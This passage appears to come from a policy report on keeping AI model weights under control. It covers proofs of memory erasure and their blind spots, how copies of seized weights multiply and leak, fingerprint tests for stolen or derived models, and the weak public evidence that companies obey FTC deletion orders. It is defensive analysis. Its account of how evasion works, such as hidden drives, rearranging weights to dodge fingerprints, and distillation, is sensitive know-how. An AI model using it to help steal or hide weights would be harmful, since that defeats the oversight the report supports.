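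If the sections are too small, a rigged device could recompute missing values before the time limit. The processor in the trial could compute 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, so the team chose patterns that would force a rigged device to compute at least 65,536. From these trials, samdorey estimates that erasing the working memory of a GB200 unit, a newer Nvidia system, would take about 43 minutes.

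Disks are much slower. The team tried to fill a 1-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. Its speed fell after about 12 gibibytes, and it averaged 160 mebibytes per second. Filling the 15 terabytes of disk space in a GB200 unit could therefore take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might shorten that time.

At that drive's speed, eight drives in parallel would take about 6.2 hours to store 30 terabytes, so a faster link would cut the 6.7 hours above by less than half an hour. Server drives can probably sustain a higher speed, so an agency should measure the speed of its own drives before planning the test.

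The share of memory covered by the guarantee also matters more at this scale. For example, if a test guarantees the erasure of 90% of a 10-terabyte store, the remaining 10% has room for a 1-terabyte model. The inspector can raise the guaranteed share by asking more questions. She needs about 690 questions to catch a device that holds back 1% of its memory, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Each question took about a tenth of a second in the Bluetooth experiment, so 690 would take over a minute. A server that replies within a millisecond could answer them all in less than a second.

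Asking more questions can't fix the seed method's weaker guarantee against unrestricted attackers. For 10 terabytes of 256-bit values and the processor speed in the Amodo trial, the proof of that guarantee counts only about 200 bits of each value. The proof therefore doesn't cover the last fifth of the store, which could hold two such models. This doesn't mean anyone knows how to hide a model there, but a court or a foreign inspector might reasonably ask for a better guarantee. Sending all the random data provides one, and an agency that already has the server in storage can usually wait the night it takes.

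Several machines have to be full at the same time. If an inspector tests one server on Monday and its neighbour on Tuesday, the operator can move the model to the neighbour before the first test and back before the second. samdorey estimates that a whole rack has about 500 terabytes to fill, and that this would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link if the drives could keep up. Network switches also have memory, and the team has not yet worked out how to erase it.

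An agency can remove the data from a seized server more simply by unplugging it, which clears the chips' memory, and shredding the drives, since new ones cost little compared with eight H100s. A proof of erasure is more useful when an operator keeps the machines running and won't let anyone take them apart. It could also help a government that must return a server with its original drives and wants to show an outside witness that no model is left on them.

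### Memory that the inspector misses

Every version of the protocol assumes that the inspector knows how much memory the device has. If the owner has fitted an extra drive that the server does not report, the inspector can fill all the declared memory and receive correct answers while the model remains intact on the extra drive. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has modified the hardware, and note that software checks of this kind can't work against someone who has.

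The hidden working space that Wei and colleagues found in solid-state drives is a similar weakness, even when nobody has added parts. An ordinary drive would overwrite much of this space as it filled up, but an owner who altered the drive's internal software could keep a model there.

An inspector can reduce this risk by comparing the server with its parts list and by opening a few drives to count the memory chips. But the test's main advantage is that nobody has to open the machine, so the more she has to take apart, the less useful the test becomes.

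Some known memory also has to stay in use during the test. samdorey expects that a stripped-down operating system could keep this below 1 gibibyte in total, but that is still enough to hold a small model or a great many passwords and encryption keys. Replacing or reprogramming this memory after the test would remove most of the remaining risk.

A proof of erasure also offers no protection against a forensic laboratory. Bursuc et al. and Gil-Pons et al. both distinguish their protocols from tools that make data permanently unrecoverable. The protocols show that the device has filled its memory with new data, but a laboratory might still find physical traces of the old data in the storage material. This matters mainly for encryption keys, so a drive that has held important keys should still be shredded.

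### Other copies

Suppose an engineer copies a model from a server to a portable drive, and the next day an inspector runs a proof of erasure on the server. The proof passes even though the drive still holds a copy. Copying did not change the file on the server, and the engineer could have deleted any log entry the copying left.

Now suppose that he never made the copy. The server would be in the same state on Tuesday morning, receive the same random data and return the same answers. The inspector sees only those answers, so she can't tell whether there is a drive in the drawer. Asking more questions would not help, because the server's answers to those would also be the same in both cases. The argument applies to any protocol, including those not yet invented, as long as all the evidence comes from the server.

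Bursuc and colleagues explicitly allow for such copies. In their model, the distant accomplice has unlimited memory and knows everything stored on the device, so he may hold a complete copy of the old data. Their theorem still holds because it concerns only what remains on the device. This model is sensible for malicious software, since the owner of an infected sensor wants the software removed and doesn't mind if its author keeps a copy elsewhere, but such a copy is the main danger when the software is a stolen AI model.

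The proof also applies only to the time of the test. An operator with another copy can load the model back onto the same server as soon as the inspector leaves. Officials who record a successful test should name the device, the memory tested and the time, and should not write that the model has been destroyed.

An inspector could go further by simultaneously testing every machine that a company declares. This would be good evidence that the model is no longer on those machines, but she would be relying on the company for a complete list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI servers, also explicitly excludes undeclared computers from its scope.

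*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared chips by comparing a data centre's actual power use with what its declared chips should draw. This might expose a hidden row of servers, but not a drive stored in a drawer, which uses no power.

A complete record of everything that had left the server since the model first arrived would be better evidence that no one had taken a copy, but agents who seize a server will almost never have one. The record would need to cover drives people carried out as well as network traffic, and it would have to begin before anyone had a reason to cheat.

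## Holding seized model weights, and how copies escape

No public report seems to describe a government seizing the weights of a large developer's unreleased model. Police have seized many phones and laptops from people accused of making illegal images with AI, and some of those devices probably held an image-generating model. These cases are the closest precedent, although they involve models that anybody could already use.

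### Models on seized devices

In May 2024 a federal grand jury charged a Wisconsin man with producing and distributing obscene images of children. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, he allegedly made thousands of images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. PetaPixel's *US Man Faces 70 Years in Prison* (2024) reported that authorities seized his laptop. Neither account mentions model files, but the laptop may well have held some. Stable Diffusion's first public version is about 4 gigabytes, and anyone has been able to download it since 2022.

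In other cases the model was probably not on the suspect's devices. New Mexico Political Report's *Albuquerque man arrested for using AI to create child porn* (2026) describes images on a suspect's phone that he allegedly made with readily available apps, which usually send pictures to a company's servers. A man arrested in Nashville in April 2026 allegedly used the online service Grok, according to the Nashville Banner's *Recent Nashville arrests highlight AI’s role in online child sexual exploitation* (2026). Seizing his devices would not have given police Grok's weights. In mid-2026, police in seven countries seized more than 460 items from 28 suspects. One suspect had reportedly used AI, but The Brussels Times' *Crypto tracing exposes child exploitation, with 28 arrested across seven nations* does not mention a model on any device.

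People can already download Stable Diffusion, so a copy leaked from an evidence room would give them nothing new. Investigators had no reason to handle the model differently from other software. They would need to handle an unreleased model from a company such as OpenAI or Google very differently.

At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked five AI companies about attempts to steal their weights. Alper noted in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few such thefts are known. The best-known leaks of weights came from people the developer had trusted. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models.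 A seizure also increases the number of people with access to a model, since police, lawyers and experts may all need it.

### How one drive becomes six copies

The usual forensic procedure for copying a seized drive has five steps:

1. A technician connects the drive through a write blocker, a device that lets her computer read the drive but not change it.
2. She copies every readable block, including deleted files and apparently empty space. The result is called an image.
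3. She computes a hash of the drive and a hash of the image, checks that they match, and records the result.
4. She seals the original, then makes a working copy for the examiner and a backup for another site.
5. Prosecutors let the defence examine the evidence, often by giving it a copy.

If the defence lawyer passes a copy to an expert, six copies exist: the original, the first image, the backup, the examiner's copy, the lawyer's and the expert's. With three defendants, each with a lawyer and an expert, there are ten, even though nobody has done anything improper. These totals exclude temporary files on the examiner's computer and any automatic backups of the agency's evidence server.

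The risk grows with each copy. Suppose every copy has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. This rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. Over a three-year case, the chance that at least one leaks is:

- with one copy, 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%
- with six copies, 1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 30%

Images of an H100 server's eight data drives would take up about 31 terabytes, so six full sets would need about 184 terabytes. An agency might put that much data on a shared server, which would give more people access to it.

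Most of these copies are unnecessary. To prove that someone stole a model, a prosecutor needs the file's name, size, hash and dates, and perhaps a few test results. The examiner can leave the weights out of the working copy and still have the messages and logs that show who took them. If the defence disputes that the file is the stolen model, its expert can check on the agency's premises.

### Altered copies

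Comparing the stored file's hash with the one recorded at seizure is a reliable way to check whether the file has changed, provided that a dishonest custodian can't also alter the record. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash using SHA-256, a common hash function.

The hash is little help in finding copies that someone has compressed or trained further. For example, rounding the weights 0.1234, −0.5678 and 0.9012 to 0.12, −0.57 and 0.90 would barely affect a model's answers but would produce an unrelated hash.

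Hashing each layer separately helps in some cases. If someone adapts a model by adding a small file of corrections and leaves the main file alone, the hashes of the original layers still match. If they train the whole model a little further, nearly all its numbers change slightly and every layer's hash changes. Rounding the numbers has the same effect. To find such copies, an examiner needs a test that measures similarity.

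### Recognising related models

Some tests compare the models' answers, so they work even when the suspect model is on someone else's server. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) looked for shared mistakes, as a teacher might to detect copying. They gave the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and chose 40 that it got wrong with confidence and that an unrelated model rarely got wrong in the same way. They then asked the suspect model each of the 40 questions four times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and counted how many of its 160 answers matched the original's choices.

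In one comparison, Qwen-2.5-7B made the same choice as its own instruction-following version on 39 of 40 questions, and the same choice as an unrelated model on only 10, the number expected from random guessing. With 40 randomly selected questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so the results depend heavily on which questions are used.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, Stemma, on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 86 of the related pairs (87.8%). Four other methods detected between 7% and 19%. Much of that gap came from presenting the questions to the two models in different formats. When the format was the same for both, the best of the other methods detected 82% and Stemma detected 90%.

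These are good results for models whose owners are not trying to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method against deliberate evasion, and they acknowledge that someone could train a model to answer differently on the public set their questions come from. The models they tested were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

If the examiner has the suspect file, she can compare the weights directly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) samples the same positions in two models and calculates how similar the numbers are. A score near 1 means the weights are almost the same, and a score near 0 means the models are unrelated. A hash would miss a copy of Mistral-7B compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, but this method scored such a copy 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

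Bin Adil and Aamir tested 13 models with documented parents and identified the right parent, out of eight candidates, every time. They had no false alarms in 107 comparisons of models from different families. But the test was too small to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 2.8%, a test of 107 independent pairs would still have about a 5% chance of showing none:

0.972¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05

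Even a low rate of false alarms would make a broad search useless. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, by Bin Adil and Aamir's count. A 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 29,000 of them. These methods are much better suited to checking a suspect model that investigators have found by other means.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined all 210 pairs of 21 published models and correctly identified every related pair. Its main tests also give an exact p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would be at least as similar as the pair being tested. This is easier to explain to a court than a similarity score alone. But the exact p-values depend on assumptions about how the models were built and trained, and a second version of the test, which is better at detecting disguised copies,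 doesn't provide them.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used internal patterns connected with refusing requests to match all 76 derived models to the correct family out of six. The test didn't allow "none of these" as an answer, so it can't show how often the method would falsely link an innocent developer's model to one of the families. A separate check found almost no similarity between eight independently trained models, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

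A 2025 dispute showed why a similarity score should be compared with the scores of unrelated models. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared statistics of the weights in different layers. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group used this approach to report a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and one from Alibaba. Huawei denied copying. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure, so 0.927 is less exceptional than it first appears. The method is also not guaranteed to work on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

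An adversary can try to make these tests miss a real copy or report a false one. Someone hiding a copy can rearrange its weights so that it gives the same answers but looks different in a direct comparison. Someone making a false accusation can manipulate a test that depends on chosen inputs. *SELF* (2025) shows a carefully designed input raising the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95%. A court should therefore let the accused see the inputs and repeat the test with different ones.

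Comparing weights directly also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic say that Chinese companies have done this with their models. Distillation doesn't require a copy of the original weights, so better custody of them would not prevent it.

Recognition tests are still useful to custodians because the records they require are small. Bin Adil and Aamir's sample of a typical model compresses to about 1.5 megabytes, and Zhang and colleagues' method needs only 40 questions and the recorded choices. An agency could make both records before destroying a seized model and use them years later to check a suspected copy, without keeping a terabyte of dangerous weights.

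### Files that intelligence agencies lost

Intelligence agencies have also lost valuable files. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. In April 2017 it released one called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Within a month, someone had used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked hundreds of thousands of computers around the world. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools.

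The CIA's loss is better understood. In the spring of 2016, Joshua Schulte, then a CIA programmer, took backup files from an isolated network and deleted logs of what he had done. WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of CIA hacking documents, called Vault 7, in March 2017. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024 for this and other crimes.

An internal CIA review estimated that a thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of the agency's data. A 1-terabyte model falls well within that range. The review also found that users shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA discovered the loss only when WikiLeaks published the files, almost a year after the theft. The review concluded that the agency might still not have known if the thief had quietly given the files to another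 state.

These leaks are strong evidence that a secret agency and an isolated network are not enough to keep a file safe. They are not a reliable guide to how often files escape, because successful custody doesn't make the news and a secret theft may never be discovered.

An encrypted model in an evidence room should be safer than a hacking tool because hardly anyone needs to open it. Hacking tools are in regular use, so many programmers and operators need access, and an agency's targets may capture a tool when it is used against them. But if a model does leak, the damage is harder to limit, because no update can make a stolen model stop working. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the tool became public, and computers with the fix were safe from it.

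### Locking up the file

The first protection is to encrypt the weights and divide the key, so that no single person can open the file. A simple way to do this uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and the custodian chooses the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. She gives three people one point each:

- the court gets (1, 12)
- the agency gets (2, 17)
- an independent inspector gets (3, 22)

Any two of them can draw the line and see that it meets the vertical axis at 7. One person alone can't, because lines of every slope pass through his point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

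Three people each hold one share, and any two shares open the file. If each holder has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.03%. The three should not work for the same boss, because their chances of being corrupt would then be less independent. The file can still be opened if one share is lost. The weakness is that anyone who controls the computer when two shares are combined can copy the readable model. The holders should therefore open the file rarely and on a machine that never leaves the room.

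The machine holding the weights should have no network connection. The CIA's network was isolated too, and Schulte still took a backup from it, so the custodian also has to control what people carry in and out. She can block the machine's ports, search visitors for drives, and keep the encrypted backups, which are easy to forget, under the same rules as the main copy.

An access log should record each time someone opens the storage room, uses a key share or reads the file. The machine should immediately send each entry over a one-way link to a second device that the first machine's administrator cannot access. The administrator could still copy the model, but could not erase the record. The independent inspector should compare the entries with the approved visits every week.

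The defence expert can work at the same site. American law already requires a similar arrangement for sexual images of children in criminal cases. The images must stay under the control of the government or the court, and the judge must refuse the defence a copy as long as the government gives the defence a reasonable opportunity to examine them at a government facility. Extending this rule to dangerous weights seems sensible, and courts can often get much the same result with a protective order.

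Defence lawyers can reasonably object that prosecutors might watch which tests the defence expert runs. The agency can give her a private room and search her for storage devices without reading her notes. It must also provide a computer that can run the model, which for a trillion parameters may mean an eight-chip server. If she needs to work remotely, a link limited to 1 megabit per second would be fast enough for text, but copying a terabyte through it would take about three months.

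### Which attackers the protections would stop

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for model weights in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organization. The levels are useful here because each is defined by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | A possible example at an evidence store |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A visitor who tries an obvious password |
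| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | A criminal who sends the same fake email to many agencies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A technician who takes a bribe |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | A foreign intelligence service using its usual methods |
| SL5 | The same hackers in their top-priority operations | The same service making this model its main target |

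Divided keys, an offline machine and independent logs address much of SL3. They are probably not enough for SL4, because a state might alter the machine before the agency buys it or recruit two of the key holders.

The companies that train these models are not secure against states either. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, but stressed that no public figures exist. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both are outside judgments, so the difference means little. AI Lab Watch found that even Google DeepMind's plans recommended no more than about SL4, and only for AI that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. It also criticized those plans for lacking detail and accountability.

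Moving weights from a company at SL3 to an ordinary evidence room could therefore make them less secure. The FBI facility that stored loose drives in open boxes would struggle to meet SL2. Agencies can't fix this in the week of a seizure, because the higher levels need special buildings, hardware and vetted staff, which take years to prepare. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop them. NIST is also drafting security controls that cover model weights, and these may eventually give evidence custodians a standard to follow.

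If a developer cooperates, the government should probably leave the weights where they are, take over the encryption keys and post its own inspectors. If the developer is defiant, the agency has to remove the drives, because the developer's engineers know the building and the software and may have left themselves a way in. The agency should keep a single encrypted copy for the court, along with the hash and the recognition records, and destroy all other copies as soon as a judge allows.

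Even if the seized weights were perfectly secured, the developer's staff would still know how they trained the model. In a later report, RAND points out that weights can be kept in one secure place, while this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people. A company with this knowledge and enough chips could train a similar model.

### Stolen chips and stolen weights

| | AI chips | Model weights |
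|---|---|---|
| Would a count reveal the theft? | Yes, if someone counts the chips themselves | No, because the original file is still there |
| How long does it take? | Minutes for a few chips, hours for hundreds of boards | Minutes to hours for a terabyte |
| How many people does it take? | One for a few chips, a team with trucks for hundreds of boards | One |
| Can police reverse it? | Yes, by recovering the chips | Only if they find every copy |
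| What does the thief still need? | Servers, power, cooling and a model | Enough chips and the software to run the model |

Large thefts of chips are easier to catch because they require a team. In New Jersey, agents could watch the smugglers' inspectors, trucks and bank transfer. Someone who copies a model can act alone and may leave only a log entry. The number of people with access is therefore a better measure of the risk than the level of physical security. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) published questions for AI companies, including how many people have privileged access to weights and how that number has changed.

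A thief who still has one copy of a model loses little when the other copies are recovered, and he can modify the one he has. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief could remove them and distribute the modified model.

A reasonable reply is that weights are useless without chips, and the largest models need many chips, so governments should concentrate on the chips, which are easier to count and harder to move. Chips are scarce in China. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips and could get only 16,000.

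But Liang needed those chips to train a frontier model, and someone who steals a finished model does not have to train it. If one copy needs 16 chips, 16,000 chips can run 1,000 copies, and each copy can usually handle several requests at once. That is too little capacity to serve a country of a billion people but enough for a large hacking operation. A criminal group could run one copy on a single suitable server, which it might rent from a company that never asks what the model is.

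Chip scarcity therefore limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model more than whether he can use it at all. It is a greater obstacle to running a service for millions of users than to an attack that needs only a few copies running for a week. The thief can also keep the file until chips become cheaper, though newer models may have made it less valuable by then.

A thief who stole a seized server with the model still on its drives would get both the chips and the weights. Agents can avoid this by removing the drives on the first day and storing them in a different building, with different staff. They should record which slot each drive came from, because the server has split the files across all eight drives.

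## Orders to delete models, and whether they were obeyed

Someone in government knows where a seized server is, but a regulator that orders a company to delete a model normally leaves the model on the company's machines and waits for the company to report the deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, pioneered these orders and has issued most of the known ones. Almost all the public evidence that companies obeyed them comes from the companies themselves.

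### From Cambridge Analytica to Rytr

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, after finding that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had collected Facebook users' data by deception. The order covered "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from that data (quoted in Wilf-Townsend 2025, *The Deletion Remedy*). Cambridge Analytica did not contest the case. It had gone into bankruptcy the year before, so little of the company was left to carry out the order.

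Those involved had already certified to Facebook that they had destroyed the same data. Facebook obtained these assurances after learning of the problem in 2015. In March 2018 it announced that it had received reports that some of the data still existed. Reporters and a former employee of the consultancy had exposed the failure to delete everything, which no routine check had caught.

The order against Everalbum, a photo app company, followed in 2021. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Lee (2025) counted at least nine FTC settlements with such a clause after Cambridge Analytica. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers give up what they gained from the wrong.

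The Rite Aid case was different because the FTC objected to how the company had used a model. It accused the pharmacy chain of unfairly using a facial recognition system supplied by another company. The February 2024 order required Rite Aid to delete the data connected with the system and any models derived from that data. That month the FTC also announced a $16.5 million settlement with Avast, an antivirus company that had sold its customers' browsing records. Avast had to delete the records it had passed to a subsidiary, along with products and algorithms derived from them.

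The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the FTC to review its final orders and seek to modify or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool drafted customer reviews. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* notes that the FTC rarely sets aside an order unless the company has asked it to.

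Rytr's case concerned fake reviews rather than unlawful training data, but it shows that an FTC order lasts only as long as the commissioners want it to. Cancelling a deletion order would help a company that had delayed or cheated, but not one that had already destroyed its model, which is a reason to set short deadlines.

### Everalbum's compliance report

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organizing photos, and also developed face recognition software that it sold to other businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had trained this software partly on its customers' photos and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

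The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* applies the name "Affected Work Product" to any models or algorithms that the company developed, in whole or in part, with biometric information from Ever's users. The final order, dated May 7, 2021, set these deadlines:

- Within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, it had to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from a picture of a face) of users who had not consented to them.
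- Also within 90 days, by August 5, 2021, it had to delete the models and algorithms.

For each category, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. It also had to submit a sworn compliance report after a year.

The public can read that report, which is unusual. The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, had asked the FTC for years to publish such reports so that people wouldn't need to file freedom of information requests. The FTC agreed to do so in this case, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

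By then Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, signed the report on May 5, 2022. The ten-page main text deals with deletion in one sentence. Paravision wrote that it had "timely submitted written statements" confirming that it deleted "the data required under Order § III (A), (B), and (C)". Part C is the clause on models, and the company reported their deletion only by citing that clause. It did not state how many models it had deleted, where they had been stored, how it erased them or who checked. An exhibit at the back contains about 30 forms in which employees acknowledge receiving the order.

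The certificate that the NIST guide recommends for a shredded office hard drive would be a better record than the published report. Paravision's earlier statements to the FTC may contain some of the missing details, but the report does not reproduce them.

The company may have deleted everything well before the deadline. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reported in May 2021 that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms. If so, the 90-day limit made no difference, and the deletion happened before the order's ten years of required record-keeping began.

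Paravision also swore that it had not trained the software it was now selling on any data from Ever. It said it used public datasets, photos of employees who had consented, and images bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent. This claim would be easier to test than the deletion. If the FTC had required a record of how the old models behaved, an examiner could have compared the new software's behavior with it, much as examiners compare a suspected copy with a stolen model.

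Paravision probably did delete the models, although nobody outside the company seems to have published evidence of it. The company had little motive to cheat, because Aley risked prosecution if he lied, it had closed the app in 2020, and it had replacement software to sell. These reasons would be much weaker for a developer with one very valuable model.

### Who ordered Clarifai to delete its models?

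In April 2026 news outlets reported that Clarifai, an American AI company, had deleted nearly three million photos from the dating site OkCupid and the face recognition models it had trained on them. The reports linked the deletion to an FTC settlement, but the FTC's own documents don't indicate that the agency ordered it.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* describes how Clarifai got the photos. In September 2014 its chief executive emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for them. The founders had invested in Clarifai, and OkCupid handed over the photos along with users' locations and demographic details. The two companies had no formal agreement, and OkCupid placed no restrictions on what Clarifai could do with the data.

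The FTC sued OkCupid's operator, Humor Rainbow, and its affiliate Match Group Americas, but not Clarifai. In the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the FTC filed on March 30, the two defendants agreed not to misrepresent their privacy practices, including the extent to which they delete personal information. The order did not require anyone to delete photos or models.

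Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It made the claim about models separately on April 16, to the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress. Her office has no laboratory to test the claim and no right to search the company's servers. Keeping a model would not have violated the OkCupid order.

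The deletion also came more than 11 years after the transfer. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai said it had not shared the data with third parties but did not say how long it had used the models. It is unknown whether models derived from them or licensed to others still exist.

The FTC alleged that OkCupid falsely told its users that it had not released their information to Clarifai. The defendants neither admitted nor denied this. In announcing the settlement, the FTC said it had to go to court to enforce its demand for information.

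| Company | What it had to delete | Public evidence of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data and work derived from it | Apparently none |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos, face embeddings and models | One sentence in a sworn report |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Data connected with the system and models derived from it | Apparently none |
| Avast, 2024 | Browsing records and algorithms derived from them | Apparently none |
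| Clarifai, 2026 | Nothing, because it was not a party | Its own statements to the FTC and a member of Congress |

Outsiders have almost no evidence of whether deletion orders work. The lack of evidence does not show that companies disobeyed, because the FTC may hold detailed reports that it has never published, and a company that deleted everything would have no reason to advertise it.

### How the FTC can check

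A company's sworn statement that it deleted a model is more credible than a press release, because perjury carries up to five years in prison under federal law. The statement works best when a named person signs it and other people at the company know whether it is true, since an engineer who sees the old model still running a year later can report a crime.

The Everalbum order gives the FTC several ways to check compliance. With ten days' notice, it can require the company to submit more sworn reports and to hand over records for inspection and copying. It can interview anyone at the company who agrees to talk. Its staff may pose as customers, which would let them obtain the company's software and test whether it behaves like the old model. The FTC also keeps its ordinary power to compel documents and testimony. The order did not require an outside expert to examine the company's machines,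 and the FTC has not announced that it used any of these powers against Paravision.

The order runs until 2041, but the records may not survive that long. Everalbum had to keep each compliance record for five years, so it could lawfully have discarded a deletion log from August 2021 in August 2026. An investigator who receives a tip in 2030 would have to rely on witnesses' memories and any copy the FTC holds.

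A company that breaks an FTC order also faces civil penalties. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. At that rate, keeping a forbidden model for a year would cost:

365 × $53,088 ≈ $19.4 million

The fine could ruin a start-up, but a large developer might have spent many times as much on training. A court can also order the company to comply, which matters more to a developer that can afford the fine. Neither penalty has any effect unless the FTC finds out that the model still exists.

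Many FTC orders on privacy and security require a company to hire an outside assessor, usually every two years. Rite Aid's order requires one for its information security programme. These assessors mainly judge whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them, rather than search for a particular file. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the two years to February 2017, a period in which Facebook learned about Cambridge Analytica, and found that the programme's controls were working effectively.

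The FTC could get much better evidence of deletion by adding a few terms to its settlements. Before deletion, an outside specialist would list every model the order covers, with its hash, its locations and a record of how it behaves. She would watch the company erase the files, check its backups and cloud accounts, and interview the engineers who had access. Six months later she would return and test the company's current products against the record. The work might take a few weeks, and the company could pay for it, as it already does for privacy assessments. She still couldn't rule out a copy on a drive in somebody's house, but a company that wanted to keep a usable copy would need more people to lie about it.

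### Backups, customers and descendants

The Everalbum order covers backups of a forbidden model in principle, but someone has to remember to delete them. Suppose a company backs up its servers automatically every night and keeps each backup for a year. If it deletes a model on day 90, the model remains in the older backups for another year. An executive who didn't know how the backups work could honestly swear on day 90 that the company had deleted the model.

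Customers may hold copies too. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once, but one that has installed the software on customers' machines has to ask for the copies back. The Everalbum order binds the company and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with it, but it has no clause on retrieving software from customers. The Rite Aid order, as Lee describes it, goes a little further by requiring the company to ask third parties that received the data to delete it and the models derived from it. A third party that has done nothing wrong may ignore such a request, and Rite Aid, which closed its last shops in 2025, is in no position to insist.

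Models that descend from the deleted one raise a harder question of wording. Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a group that promotes free enterprise, listed the order's reach over derived models among the questions the Everalbum settlement left open. Three cases show where the difficulty begins:

- Engineers train the old model a little further on new photos. The result still contains what the old model learned from Ever's users, so it clearly falls under the order.
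- They train a new model to imitate the old model's answers. They never show it a user's photo, but the company has arguably still used those photos to develop it, "in part" and at one remove.
- They use the old model to sort or label a set of lawfully bought photos, and then train a new model on the result. The link to Ever's users is weaker still, though the company has saved money because of them.

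The Cambridge Analytica wording covers work that "originated" even partly from the data, so it seems to cover the second case more clearly than Everalbum's wording does. No order appears to draw the line explicitly. The line is also hard to enforce, because the second case is a form of distillation, which comparing weights can't detect.

Washington Legal Foundation also asked whether an order like this destroys intellectual property rights or only a company's use of them. On the narrower reading, a company can keep its code, its designs and what its engineers learned, and build a replacement from lawful data. Paravision seems to have done this. This is reasonable when the wrong was in the data, because the replacement uses nobody's photos without permission. It would give no protection if a government had ordered the deletion because of what the model could do, since the replacement could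 presumably do the same.

### Is deletion a fair punishment?

*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) argued that the FTC should use existing law to deprive wrongdoers of the technology they build from unlawfully collected images. A company that deletes only the photos keeps the model, which may be why it wanted the photos. A fine could take away the profit, but the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. The Next Web explained that this is why the OkCupid settlement included no financial penalty.

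Deletion could be a strong deterrent. Suppose a company has a model worth $100 million, $5 million of which comes from data it collected unlawfully, and there is a 10% chance that a regulator finds out. If the regulator can take only the $5 million gain, the company's expected loss from cheating is $0.5 million, so cheating is still profitable. If the regulator can have the whole model destroyed, the expected loss is $10 million, twice the gain.

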